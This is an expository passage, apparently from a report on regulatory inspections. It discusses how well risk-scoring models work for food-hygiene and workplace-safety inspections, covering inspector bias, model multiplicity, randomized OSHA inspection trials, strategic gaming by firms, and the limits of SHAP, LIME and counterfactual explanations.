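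Inspectors from more than one group had visited most of the restaurants, so *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) could test whether purple inspectors were stricter or had worse restaurants. In restaurants that another group had also inspected, the purple group still cited critical violations 40.2% of the time and the brown group 2.5%, so most of the difference came from the inspectors. Kannan and colleagues describe the feature as the group that made the previous inspection, but Singh and colleagues describe it as the group that makes the current one. If the second description is right, the model was partly predicting the behaviour of the inspector the city was about to send.

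This affected diners as well as restaurant owners, because purple inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre of the city. Singh and colleagues simulated the schedule over 16 periods of 60 days. In five of Chicago's nine regions, inspectors would have found critical violations later than the city average, and in two of them at least ten days later. Retraining the model without the inspector feature narrowed the gaps between inspector groups but did not close them, probably because the remaining features were proxies for the missing one. Using the scores only to reorder visits within each group's existing workload worked better.

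Inspectors may help an owner fix a problem on the spot instead of citing it, so a low citation rate doesn't prove that an inspector is lax. A model trained on the citations cannot distinguish these inspectors from lax ones. *Beyond Ads* (2021) warns that such models may direct more visits to places where inspectors are strictest.

It is also unclear whether the model helped once Chicago used it. Kannan and colleagues examined 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 complaint-driven inspections from 2010 to 2018. They reasoned that if the model was helping inspectors catch problems earlier, inspectors responding to complaints should not be finding more violations than before. Citation rates rose after 2015 in both kinds of inspection, though better inspector training or restaurants opening and closing could explain the rise. Chicago at least ran less risk of the spiral in the two-district example,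 because the model only changed the order of visits and every restaurant still got one.

Labels can also be out of date. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, scored restaurants in Santa Clara County, California, by their latest inspection result, giving it less weight as it aged. The score flagged none of eight restaurants that the county later closed because of vermin. After Bhat and colleagues added customer reviews posted since the last inspection, it flagged seven of the eight, along with two restaurants from a small comparison group. They could not tell whether a flagged restaurant that stayed open was a false alarm or had since cleaned up.

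Eight closures are too few to conclude much about the reviews. Bhat and colleagues also report that scheduling visits by the score based on past inspections found major violations 69 days sooner than visiting the longest-waiting restaurants first. However, when they compared visiting 30% of restaurants with visiting all of them, the smaller programme missed about half of the major violations.

### Lombardy's scorecard

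Inspectors have their own causal theories, and a model can show that the records do not fit them. In Lombardy, the workplace safety services used a scorecard based on inspectors' experience to choose which construction sites to visit. The OECD's *Applying machine learning techniques to inspections* describes a pilot in which analysts tested the scorecard against past inspections in five of the region's eight provincial subdivisions.

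Some of the expected warning signs, including the value of the construction work, barely predicted non-compliance. Complex sites in Italy have a safety supervisor, and the scorecard treated a supervisor with many sites as a risk because each site would presumably get less attention. But in the records, supervisors with only one site or very few were strongly associated with non-compliance. The OECD suggests that these supervisors may have little experience or a bad reputation. If so, experience is a confounder, and giving these supervisors more sites would not make Lombardy's sites safer.

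Selective labels could also have produced the reversal. The scorecard gave fewer points to sites whose supervisor had few other sites, so inspectors may have visited them mainly when something else looked wrong. That alone would make these supervisors look worse in the records. A company's past compliance was a good predictor, and the trend over several inspections was more informative than the last result alone. The OECD gives no sample size or accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how firm any of these patterns are.

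### Equally accurate models that disagree

Equally good models for predicting breaches often use different features, so a model's accuracy doesn't show that its features cause breaches. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this variety among good models the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that an analyst with many different but equally good models cannot determine which of them generated the data.

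Suppose the inspectorate trains two models. One relies on filing dates and complaints, and the other on a restaurant's size and age. With either model, inspectors would find 300 breaches in 1,000 visits, but only 700 restaurants are on both lists. The other 300 on the first list get a visit because the inspectorate happened to choose the first model. An official could truthfully tell the noodle bar's owner that late filing put the bar on the list, even though an equally accurate model that doesn't use filing dates would have left it off.

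Researchers have recently measured how much such models disagree, mostly with data on criminal reoffending. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool used in Catalan prisons since 2009. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models that were almost equally accurate and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. The weights on individual features varied widely, but two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of the people in the test set. For roughly 30% of people, at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the rest, and most of these people were close to the cut-off between the two predictions.

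The disagreement can be greater. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) examined more than two million small decision trees of comparable accuracy, trained on data about the American COMPAS score. About 52% of people received conflicting predictions. One dissenting tree among the two million was enough to count as a conflict, so this figure can make the disagreement seem worse than it is. But conflicts were nearly as common, at 48%, with only 500 trees trained in the ordinary way with varied data and settings. A supervisor could run this check on its own model without much effort.

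A feature's importance also depends on which good models one looks at. In *CASHomon Sets* (2026), most models in one collection gave a feature about prior offences either almost no importance or close to the maximum. In another collection of similarly accurate models, many gave it between a quarter and 60% of the maximum. Even a perfect reading of one model's weights therefore reveals little about what matters in the world.

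Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, so that the prisoner gets the benefit of the doubt. This would work less well for an inspectorate with a fixed number of visits, because taking one restaurant off the list puts another on it.

### When good prediction is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions can be made without knowing what causes the outcome. They compare two people. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which makes sense only if dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and needs to know only how likely rain is. Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions of the second kind prediction policy problems, and their examples include targeting health inspections.

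They express the difference in a formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff. The benefit of doing slightly more of the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

The first term is the value of the action in itself, which depends on Y and so requires a prediction of Y. The second is how much the action changes Y, multiplied by the value of that change, and it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for an umbrella, because an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, while the first is zero for a rain dance, which has no value in itself.

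Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea on hip and knee replacements, which are painful and do little good for a patient who will soon die. Among older Americans who had the operation in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. Among the 10% of patients their model ranked as riskiest, about 24% died in that period. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused some of them, which would have made the second term matter.

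The inspectorate's choice of restaurants can fit this pattern. A restaurant is either in breach or not when the inspector walks in, and the visit cannot change that. If the aim is to find as many existing breaches as possible, it does not matter why late filers have warm fridges. A useful feature can even be an effect of the breach, such as customers searching online for symptoms of food poisoning. Chicago tried a system called FINDER, which used Google search and location data to spot restaurants whose visitors later made such searches. Kannan and colleagues report that inspectors found violations in 52.3% of the 132 restaurants it sent them to, compared with 22.7% in routine inspections. Routine inspections have to cover every restaurant, so their rate would be lower in any case.

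The argument holds only if the aim is to find breaches. Suppose one restaurant has a 40% risk of a breach next year, which a visit would reduce to 38% because its owner ignores inspectors. Another has a 20% risk, which a visit would reduce to 5%. An inspectorate should visit the first to find breaches, but the second to prevent them. Athey makes the same distinction between the cases most at risk and those where intervening helps most, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) criticises prediction models that leave out the effect of the decision itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Hermstrüwer (2019) asks whether it would be legally proportionate to act only against petty offenders if they respond to enforcement and serious offenders do not. He knew of no systematic analysis of this question.

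The model also has to predict well for the restaurants the inspectorate is choosing among, and it has to predict breaches rather than citations. High accuracy on past visits does not establish either. In the two-district example, a model that ignored South could look accurate for years because nobody would be recording the breaches it missed.

The pattern must also continue to hold once the inspectorate uses it. Athey warns that people may change whatever a model measures once something depends on it. If owners learn that late filing attracts inspectors, the overstretched ones may file on time without fixing the fridge. The filing date would then stop predicting breaches. Fridge temperature, if the inspectorate could measure it remotely, would be much harder to improve without making the food safer.

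Even if a model meets all these conditions, whether its choices are fair to the people it singles out is a separate question.

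## How a supervisor can obtain causal evidence

The food inspectorate may want to know why restaurants breach hygiene rules, what its visits change, or why the noodle bar's fridge was at 11°C. These are all causal questions, but they need different evidence.

The inspectorate has to change a suspected cause at some restaurants and see whether breaches become rarer there to learn why restaurants breach the rules. It could offer a free bookkeeper to half of the owners who file late, chosen by lottery. If fewer of their restaurants than of the others were later in breach, overwork would be one of the causes. The inspectorate has to compare similar restaurants with and without a visit to learn what its visits change, and somebody has to look at a particular fridge to learn why it is warm.

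### Outcomes with and without a visit

The effect of an inspection is the difference between what happens to a firm with the inspection and what would have happened without it. Statisticians write these outcomes as Y(1) and Y(0). Suppose Y is 1 if the firm is in breach next year and 0 otherwise. A visit prevents a breach at a firm with Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. An inspector either visits a firm or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same firm. Supervisors can only estimate the average effect for a group of firms.

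As with the restaurants at 40% and 20% risk, visits can prevent more breaches among firms with a lower risk score:

| | Type X firms | Type Y firms |
|---|---|---|
| In breach next year without a visit | 30% | 15% |
| In breach next year with a visit | 28% | 5% |
| Breaches that 100 visits prevent | 2 | 10 |

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* expresses the two ways of choosing, by risk or by effect, as formulas. A supervisor that targets risk visits a firm with features x if E[Y(0) | x] > t, meaning that its expected outcome without a visit is above some threshold t. A supervisor that targets the effect visits if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x] > t, meaning that the expected reduction is above the threshold. (The paper subtracts the other way round, because its outcomes are benefits and a breach is a harm.)

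The inspectorate cannot get these percentages from its ordinary records. Its inspectors went to restaurants where something looked wrong, so the visited restaurants may do worse the following year than the others even if every visit helped. Comparing the same restaurants before and after a visit can overstate the benefit, because a restaurant inspected after an unusually bad month will often improve even without a visit.

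### Random inspections

Assigning visits entirely by lottery solves both problems. On average, the visited and unvisited groups will have the same kinds of owners and kitchens, and will also be alike in ways that nobody recorded. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the visits caused the difference.

California's workplace safety agency selected some firms in hazardous industries at random for inspection. Levine (2012) told a US House committee that he and his co-authors had compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms in the same industries and regions, and found that the inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4%. According to a US Department of Labor review, the cost of injuries also fell, and the study found no evidence of lower employment at the inspected firms.

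Supervisors can test other tools in a similar way. *The effect of the Labour Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on compliance* compared Norwegian home-care services that received inspections, guidance or neither. Inspections raised compliance overall, while guidance had no significant effect. An improvement from guidance would have suggested that some employers broke the rules because they did not know them.

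Random visits also show how common breaches are. Campusano, Pérez and Wagner (2025) used them in *Compliance measurement and labour regulation enforcement* to estimate that inspectors would sanction 13% of small and medium-sized firms in Chile. A supervisor can also use the results as training labels that do not depend on anyone's suspicions, as the French family benefits agency does with random audits.

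The number of restaurants needed for a trial depends on how small an effect the supervisor wants to detect. By the usual statistical conventions, the inspectorate would need about 140 type Y restaurants in each group to detect a fall from 15% to 5%. To detect the fall from 30% to 28% among type X restaurants, it would need about 8,000 in each group, which is more than it has. It would also have to visit both groups at the end of the trial to learn how many of the unvisited restaurants were in breach. Each visit the lottery assigns to a low-risk restaurant also leaves inspectors with one fewer visit for high-risk restaurants.

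Inspectors may also fail to follow the lottery. The U.S. Department of Labor declined to treat one study of American safety inspections as a true trial because inspectors never visited some of the firms drawn. If inspectors skip the firms that are hardest to reach, for example, the visited firms no longer resemble the unvisited ones. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing all the firms drawn with all the firms not drawn, whether or not anyone visited them. This comparison understates the effect of an inspection, however, because it counts some firms as inspected that never were.

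### Ten years of American workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners can inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA chose some of its inspections through a programme called Site-Specific Targeting, part of which worked as a lottery. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the lottery to measure what inspections achieve and whether OSHA could have chosen better targets.

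Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries. It put roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Each local office stated how many workplaces it could inspect, and software drew that number at random, starting with the primary list. An inspector then arrived unannounced, looked for hazards, and discussed them with the managers. Fines could follow a few weeks later.

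Johnson and colleagues studied the lists from 2001 to 2010. After removing cases in which the lottery had not decided who got a visit, they were left with 6,977 listings that the software had drawn and 9,164 that it had not. The same workplace could appear in several years. Employers had to log injuries whether or not an inspector came, so the researchers could compare outcomes without visiting the workplaces. Data on later injuries were missing for 15% of the listings, but about equally often in both groups.

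The workplaces drawn had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries (those that caused days away from work) over the year of the draw and the next four. But inspectors reached only 78% of these workplaces in that time, and they inspected 28% of the others. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimate that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. They value this reduction at roughly $125,000, about 35 times what OSHA spent on the inspection.

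The study's funder, Arnold Ventures, was more cautious. Its report *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* relies on the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, which covered four years instead of five. In that analysis, workplaces randomly selected for inspection had 3% fewer injuries, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures adjusted for selected workplaces that were not inspected, but not for unselected workplaces that were inspected later, and estimated 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. It called the evidence "highly suggestive but not yet strong". At the researchers' value of about $53,500 per injury, preventing even 0.8 injuries would be worth more than ten times the $3,400 that an inspection cost OSHA. This comparison excludes what employers spent on fixing hazards.

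To compare ways of choosing targets, Johnson and colleagues split the lottery data in half and trained two models on one half. One model predicted how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection. The other, a causal forest, estimated how many injuries an inspection would avert, using many decision trees to identify the types of workplace where the drawn and undrawn groups differed most. They then used the other half of the data to measure how much inspections had helped at the workplaces each model would have picked. They did this for 250 different splits and applied the results to OSHA's full lists.

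Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their results for the same number of inspections:

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries averted, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Injury rate two years earlier, with a lottery (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest estimated effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

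*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the researchers' summary, reports that better targeting of inspections could have prevented up to 16,000 injuries over the decade. Ranking workplaces by four years of past injuries, which requires no machine learning and which an official could explain in one sentence, achieved three quarters of that gain. Conversable Economist attributes this to injury rates fluctuating from year to year. A workplace with one bad year may already have fixed the problem, while one with four bad years probably has not. Predicting injuries with a model added 0.2 to the total, and estimating the effect of an inspection added another 0.1.

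Even that 0.1 is uncertain. When Johnson and colleagues looked only at the lists from 2007 to 2010, the ranking by predicted injuries did slightly better. Being drawn for inspection averted 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year at the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest estimated effects. The margins of error were wide enough that either ranking could be better. The estimated gain from causal targeting has also changed with the method. It was 66% in a 2017 version of the study, which used a different algorithm, but by 2019 the researchers thought OSHA could have averted more than twice as many injuries.

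In the example of type X and type Y firms, inspections have less effect on the riskier firms. At OSHA they mostly had more effect at riskier workplaces, perhaps because an inspection can avert many injuries only where there are many to avert. Effects are also harder to learn than risks. Johnson and colleagues could check their predicted injuries against those that uninspected workplaces later reported, and the predictions accounted for about 70% of the variation. But they could not check the estimated effect for any workplace, because nobody observes the actual effect. Inspections for food hygiene or money laundering might follow a different pattern, and a supervisor in one of those fields would need its own trial to find out.

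The gains in the table are simulated, since OSHA never used these rules. Some of the gain may also come from choosing larger workplaces, because the model predicted the total number of injuries, while OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers. Inspections may also have effects that the trial missed, for instance if managers improve safety after an inspector visits another of their company's sites. Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied such effects separately in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (2017). They are hard to measure because workplaces in the same company or town have much else in common.

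### Cutoffs, timing and matched comparisons

Without a lottery, a supervisor can look for a natural experiment, in which a rule or accident determined which firms got an inspection for reasons unrelated to how they would otherwise have done. For example, a workplace could get onto OSHA's primary list for 2002 only if it had a rate of more than 14 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2000. A workplace with a rate of 14.1 is probably much like one with 13.9, but it was far more likely to get an inspection. A regression discontinuity design compares workplaces just above and just below such a cutoff.

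Johnson and colleagues found that being just above the primary cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 31 percentage points and reduced serious injuries the following year by 6.7%. If the inspections caused the whole reduction, each one cut injuries by 0.067 / 0.31, or about 22%. That is more than twice the 9% from the lottery. The researchers note that the 22% applies only to workplaces near the cutoff and to the following year. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) used the same cutoff and found an effect of similar size in the first year, mostly in manufacturing, but none in later years.

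A cutoff takes little work to study because the supervisor already has the data. But the comparison applies only to firms near the cutoff, needs many of them, and is invalid if firms can adjust their figures to stay below it. A separate U.S. Department of Labor evaluation of the programme (2016) included a randomised trial with 2,520 worksites and a cutoff study with 7,045. Neither found a statistically significant effect, but the results were so imprecise that they were compatible with inspections cutting injury rates by as much as 40%.

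A supervisor can also compare firms inspected at different times. The OSHA study that the Department of Labor declined to treat as a trial compared firms inspected in March or April with firms inspected in November or December of the same year. If inspections work quickly, the firms inspected in spring should have fewer injuries that year. The method cannot detect effects that take more than about nine months to appear.

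Without a lottery or natural experiment, analysts can compare firms that look alike in the records and state the assumptions they need. In *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, Watson (2025) matched plants that were fined after surprise OSHA inspections with similar inspected plants that were not fined. He assumes that the difference between the two groups would have stayed the same without the fines. On that assumption, fines below $100 per worker raised employment by about 5% and made plants less likely to close, while larger fines raised the chance of closure by 70%. His explanation is that some managers wrongly believe fixing a hazard will be unprofitable, and do better once OSHA forces them to fix it.

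Watson supports the assumption by showing how the two groups developed before the inspections, but this cannot prove it. If a manager had recently started neglecting the plant, the neglect could lead to both a large fine and a closure, and the fine would appear to have caused the closure. Researchers have to think of such confounders one by one. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), which compares ticket inspectors in uniform with inspectors in plain clothes, adjusts for how accessible each place is by public transport and excludes coordinated operations from the main analysis because they differ systematically from ordinary inspections. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the assumptions behind such comparisons are sometimes impossible to test.

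### Firms that learn what raises their score

Firms may react to a risk score as well as to a visit. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement, where people change something that makes the true outcome better, from gaming, where they change the model's prediction but not the outcome.

In their model, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises

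f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the score, with higher scores being better for the person, and c is the cost of the change. The improvement that a scoring rule brings about is the average true outcome after everyone has reacted, minus the average before. An owner may file on time but keep a warm fridge, for example, if filing takes ten minutes, a new fridge costs €2,000, and both would improve the score equally.

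Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that bring about improvement can also work out what causes what. Their proof uses a hypothetical tool that takes any data and any list of changes people could make, and either produces a rule that leads to improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose the inspectorate knows that complaints and breaches are directly linked, but not which causes the other. It specifies that owners can change only the number of complaints, and requests a rule that would reduce breaches. If the tool produces one, complaints cause breaches; if none exists, breaches cause complaints. By doing this once for each link, the inspectorate could find the direction of every link in its data, which is generally impossible from records alone.

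The proof assumes that the data contain no hidden confounders, and that whenever one factor causes another, some change to the first would improve the second on average. Miller and colleagues also stress that they have not shown that good incentives are impossible. A supervisor can get the causal knowledge it needs from experiments, such as the lottery for free bookkeepers, but it cannot expect that a model trained only to predict breaches will happen to reward the right changes.

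However, a feature can encourage improvement without being a cause. Complaints do not make food unsafe, but an owner who wants fewer of them may find that the easiest way is to serve safer food. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule that uses only an effect of the outcome still leads to improvement, because changing the cause along with the effect takes less effort than faking the effect alone. If free desserts would keep unhappy customers quiet, a rule based on complaints could lead to gaming instead. The inspectorate therefore needs to know how much money and effort each change would take the owner, as well as how it would affect the food.

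Johnson and colleagues looked for gaming at OSHA. If employers had under-reported injuries to stay off the lists, an unusual number of workplaces should have reported rates just below the cutoffs, but they found no such cluster. They also found that uninspected workplaces just above a cutoff did not become safer, even though they had faced a greater threat of inspection. These findings are limited evidence about a published risk score, because OSHA's cutoffs usually changed from year to year and applied to injuries from two years earlier, and employers learned that they were on a list only when the inspector arrived. A restaurant owner who knew that late filing added 0.11 to the score would find it much easier to respond. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which also studies people who can change their true outcomes, describes theoretical work in the field as still far from usable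 in real social settings.

### Why this firm was in breach

Even a perfect trial cannot establish what caused a breach at one particular firm. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) gives the example of Ann, who has a headache. A large trial can show how likely aspirin is to help her, but if she has taken aspirin and the headache has gone, the trial cannot show whether it would have gone anyway. Courts usually have to answer this second kind of question, about what caused something that has already happened.

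*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) gives the example of a trial in which a medicine raises the share of children in good health from one third to two thirds. Of 90 children who took it, 60 would be healthy. If the medicine never harms anyone, 30 of those 60 would have been healthy without it, so the chance that a given healthy child owes their health to the medicine is 50%. But the trial would produce the same figures if the medicine harmed the 30 children who would have been healthy without it and cured the other 60. The chance would then be 100%.

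The quantity in question is P(Y(0) = 0 | Y(1) = 1), the probability that a child who is healthy with the medicine would have been ill without it. A trial shows how often children are healthy with and without the medicine, but not what would happen to the same child in both cases. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) confirms that randomisation cannot determine this probability without further assumptions. Researchers can narrow the range of possible values by measuring steps between cause and effect, but *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* finds that this may help only modestly, even under ideal conditions.

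Suppose the inspectorate ran a trial of free fridge servicing, and the breach rate was 20% without servicing and 10% with it. The noodle bar got no servicing and was in breach. By the same arithmetic, the chance that servicing would have prevented a breach at such a restaurant is between 50% and 100%. This chance is an average over all unserviced restaurants in breach, and the noodle bar's fridge may have a fault that no routine service would fix.

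An inspector in the kitchen can do better by checking the thermostat, looking for blocked vents and examining the door. Suppose the inspector finds that the door's rubber seal is torn. The owner replaces the seal and changes nothing else, and by the next morning the fridge is at 4°C. This small experiment on the fridge in question is convincing because a fridge that has been warm for weeks is very unlikely to cool by 7°C overnight on its own.

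For many breaches, no such test is possible. If a bank failed to check a suspicious payment last year, an investigator cannot repeat that day with one more employee. The investigator can still read the emails, find out who received the alert and ask why that person closed it. This evidence may be incomplete, but it is about this bank, whereas the bank's risk score is based on what happened at other banks.

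## What explanation methods compute and what they leave out

A torn door seal explains why the noodle bar's fridge was warm, but not why the model gave the bar a score of 0.40. If the model has 500 trees, officials cannot find out why by reading it. They can then run a second program to produce an account of the score, called a post-hoc explanation. Some of these programs divide a score among the features. Others fit a simpler model around one case, or search for changes to the file that would have lowered the score.

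### Dividing a score among the features

Suppose a model scores restaurants using only late filing and high staff turnover. A restaurant with neither scores 0.10, one with only late filing scores 0.30, one with only high turnover scores 0.20, and one with both scores 0.60. A pizzeria with both scores 0.50 more than a restaurant with neither, and the pizzeria's owner asks how much of that difference comes from filing late.

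The answer depends on which feature one adds first. Late filing adds 0.20 on its own (from 0.10 to 0.30), but 0.40 if turnover is already high (from 0.20 to 0.60). In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied a similar problem, how to divide the winnings of a joint game among its players, and proposed averaging over every possible order. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the formula as

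φᵢ = Σ [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, n is the number of features, and g(T) is the score when only the features in the set T are present. The sum runs over every set T that leaves out i, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as T. With two features, the divisor is always 2:

- Late filing: (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30
- Staff turnover: (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20

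The shares add up to exactly 0.50, so they seem to account for the whole difference. Twenty features form more than a million sets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample. The best-known program is SHAP. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that a British survey found SHAP among the explanation methods financial firms use most.

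### What replaces an absent feature

A model cannot calculate a score from a blank, so the program must substitute a value for any absent feature. The calculation for the pizzeria used filing on time and low turnover as the substitutes. SHAP instead uses values from other restaurants and averages the resulting scores. It can take these values from all restaurants, or only from those that match the pizzeria on the features that are present.

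Suppose that of 100 restaurants, 40 have both features, 40 have neither, 10 only file late and 10 only have high turnover. Their average score is 0.33. The pizzeria's shares are then:

| What replaces an absent feature | Starting score | Late filing | Staff turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing on time, low turnover | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Values from all restaurants | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Values from restaurants that match on the present features | 0.33 | 0.145 | 0.125 |

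The pizzeria, the model and the score of 0.60 are the same in every row. The last two rows differ because late filing and high turnover tend to occur together. When only late filing is held fixed, a program that draws on all restaurants fills in high turnover half the time and gets an average score of 0.45. A program that draws only on late filers fills in high turnover 80% of the time and gets 0.54, so late filing receives credit for some of the effect of turnover. Likewise, when only turnover is held fixed, it receives credit for some of the effect of late filing.

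Matching can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues describe a model that copies its first input, in data where the second input always equals the first. When both inputs are 1, matching gives each a share of 0.25. Drawing on all cases gives the first input 0.5 and the second nothing. Janzing and colleagues recommend drawing on all cases because this result reflects how the model works.

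*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether an explanation should include a feature's indirect influence. Suppose the inspectorate's model uses the filing date but not the owner's nationality, and owners of one nationality file late more often. An explanation that gives nationality a share of the prediction would mislead an engineer who wants to know what the model uses, but an auditor who suspects that the filing date is a proxy for nationality might want to see that share.

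Both choices also have practical drawbacks. Matching cases requires a model of how all the features are related. Drawing on all cases can produce impossible files, such as a restaurant that opened last month and failed an inspection three years ago, and the model's scores for these may be meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends drawing on all cases for debugging and matching for questions about predictive importance. It also endorses a call for every paper to specify which kind of Shapley value it reports, since an earlier review found at least four.

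### Changing the file and changing the restaurant

An analyst can change "late" to "on time" in the pizzeria's file and watch the score fall. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a model's inputs from the real features of the thing it describes, and point out that this kind of test concerns only the inputs. They write the result as E[Y | do(X = x)], where Y is the model's output. The same notation applies to making every owner file on time, but in that case Y was a breach, which filing on time would not prevent.

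Real changes also have side effects that edits to a file do not. If the pizzeria's bookkeeper had not quit, the declaration might have arrived on time. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes such effects into account by asking what the absent features would be if someone actively set the others. This requires a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The same 100 restaurants give different shares under different graphs:

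| Causal graph | Late filing | Staff turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover causes late filing | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Late filing causes turnover | 0.205 | 0.065 |
| An overstretched owner causes both | 0.16 | 0.11 |

If turnover causes late filing, turnover gets the larger share, because it raises the score both directly and by delaying filing. The records are identical in all three cases, so the inspectorate would need experiments or outside knowledge to choose a graph. Even with the right graph, the inspectorate would learn only how to divide up the score, not whether turnover makes kitchens less safe.

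### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complex model near one case. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the noodle bar's file and runs them all through the model. It then looks for the weights β that minimise

Σ w(z) × [f(z) − β₀ − β·z]²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is its score, and w(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. Most versions add a penalty that keeps the weights small. The result is a simple weighted sum that roughly reproduces the model's scores for restaurants similar to the noodle bar, and the program reports its weights as the explanation.

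The result depends on how far the copies may differ from the original. The noodle bar is two years old, and the three-tree model adds 0.12 for late filers that have been open under three years but only 0.03 for older ones. If the program varies the age by up to six months, no copy reaches three years and age gets a weight of zero. If it varies the age by up to two years, some copies pass three years and age gets a clear negative weight. Each explanation describes the model correctly over its own range, but an owner who received only the first would conclude that age played no part.

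### Searching for a lower score

A counterfactual explanation identifies input changes that would have changed the output. To find one, a program looks for the altered file x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) from the real file x, on the condition that f(x′) is below some cutoff t. Suppose that restaurants with a score of 0.35 or more get a visit. In the three-tree model, any one of these changes would have kept the noodle bar off the list:

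| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| One complaint instead of two | 0.26 |
| Declaration on time | 0.29 |
| Open for three years instead of two | 0.31 |

All three statements are true, and anyone who can run the model can check them. Which one is "closest" depends on whether the distance formula treats a complaint as a bigger change than a year or a late form. With more features, there are many more explanations to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features.

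The complaint counterfactual could be very useful to the owner if one of the two complaints was about the restaurant next door, because the owner would then know that this mistake put the noodle bar on the list. The counterfactuals are much less useful as advice. The owner cannot make the restaurant a year older, and none of the three changes would cool the fridge. If many owners lowered their scores, the cutoff might also fall, because the inspectorate would still make 1,000 visits.

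### Equal shares from models that behave differently

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive share does not always mean that more of a feature would raise the score, though people often read it that way. Suppose a model uses only the number of seats, the average score is 0.20, and a restaurant with 24 seats scores 0.40. The shares have to add up to the difference between the two scores, so seats get a share of 0.20 whether a 25th seat would raise the score or lower it.

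The theorem covers methods with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference from the average, and when a model just adds up separate effects, each feature's share must depend only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. Suppose an official uses the shares to judge whether a model's score rises or falls as a feature increases. Sensitivity is the chance that the official recognises a fall, and specificity the chance that the official recognises a rise. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

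specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

in the worst case, and an official who ignored the model and tossed a coin would do equally well. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the case and any share, some model has both. It requires a type of model flexible enough to behave differently near the case and far from it, as neural networks can, and comparison data that include cases some distance away. The theorem doesn't apply to simple linear models, for which these methods give the right answer.

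A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They explained 20 cases per network and used the explanations to judge whether the output was sensitive to a feature and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the area around a case did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. The experiments did not include boosted trees, so a supervisor that uses such models would have to run its own test.

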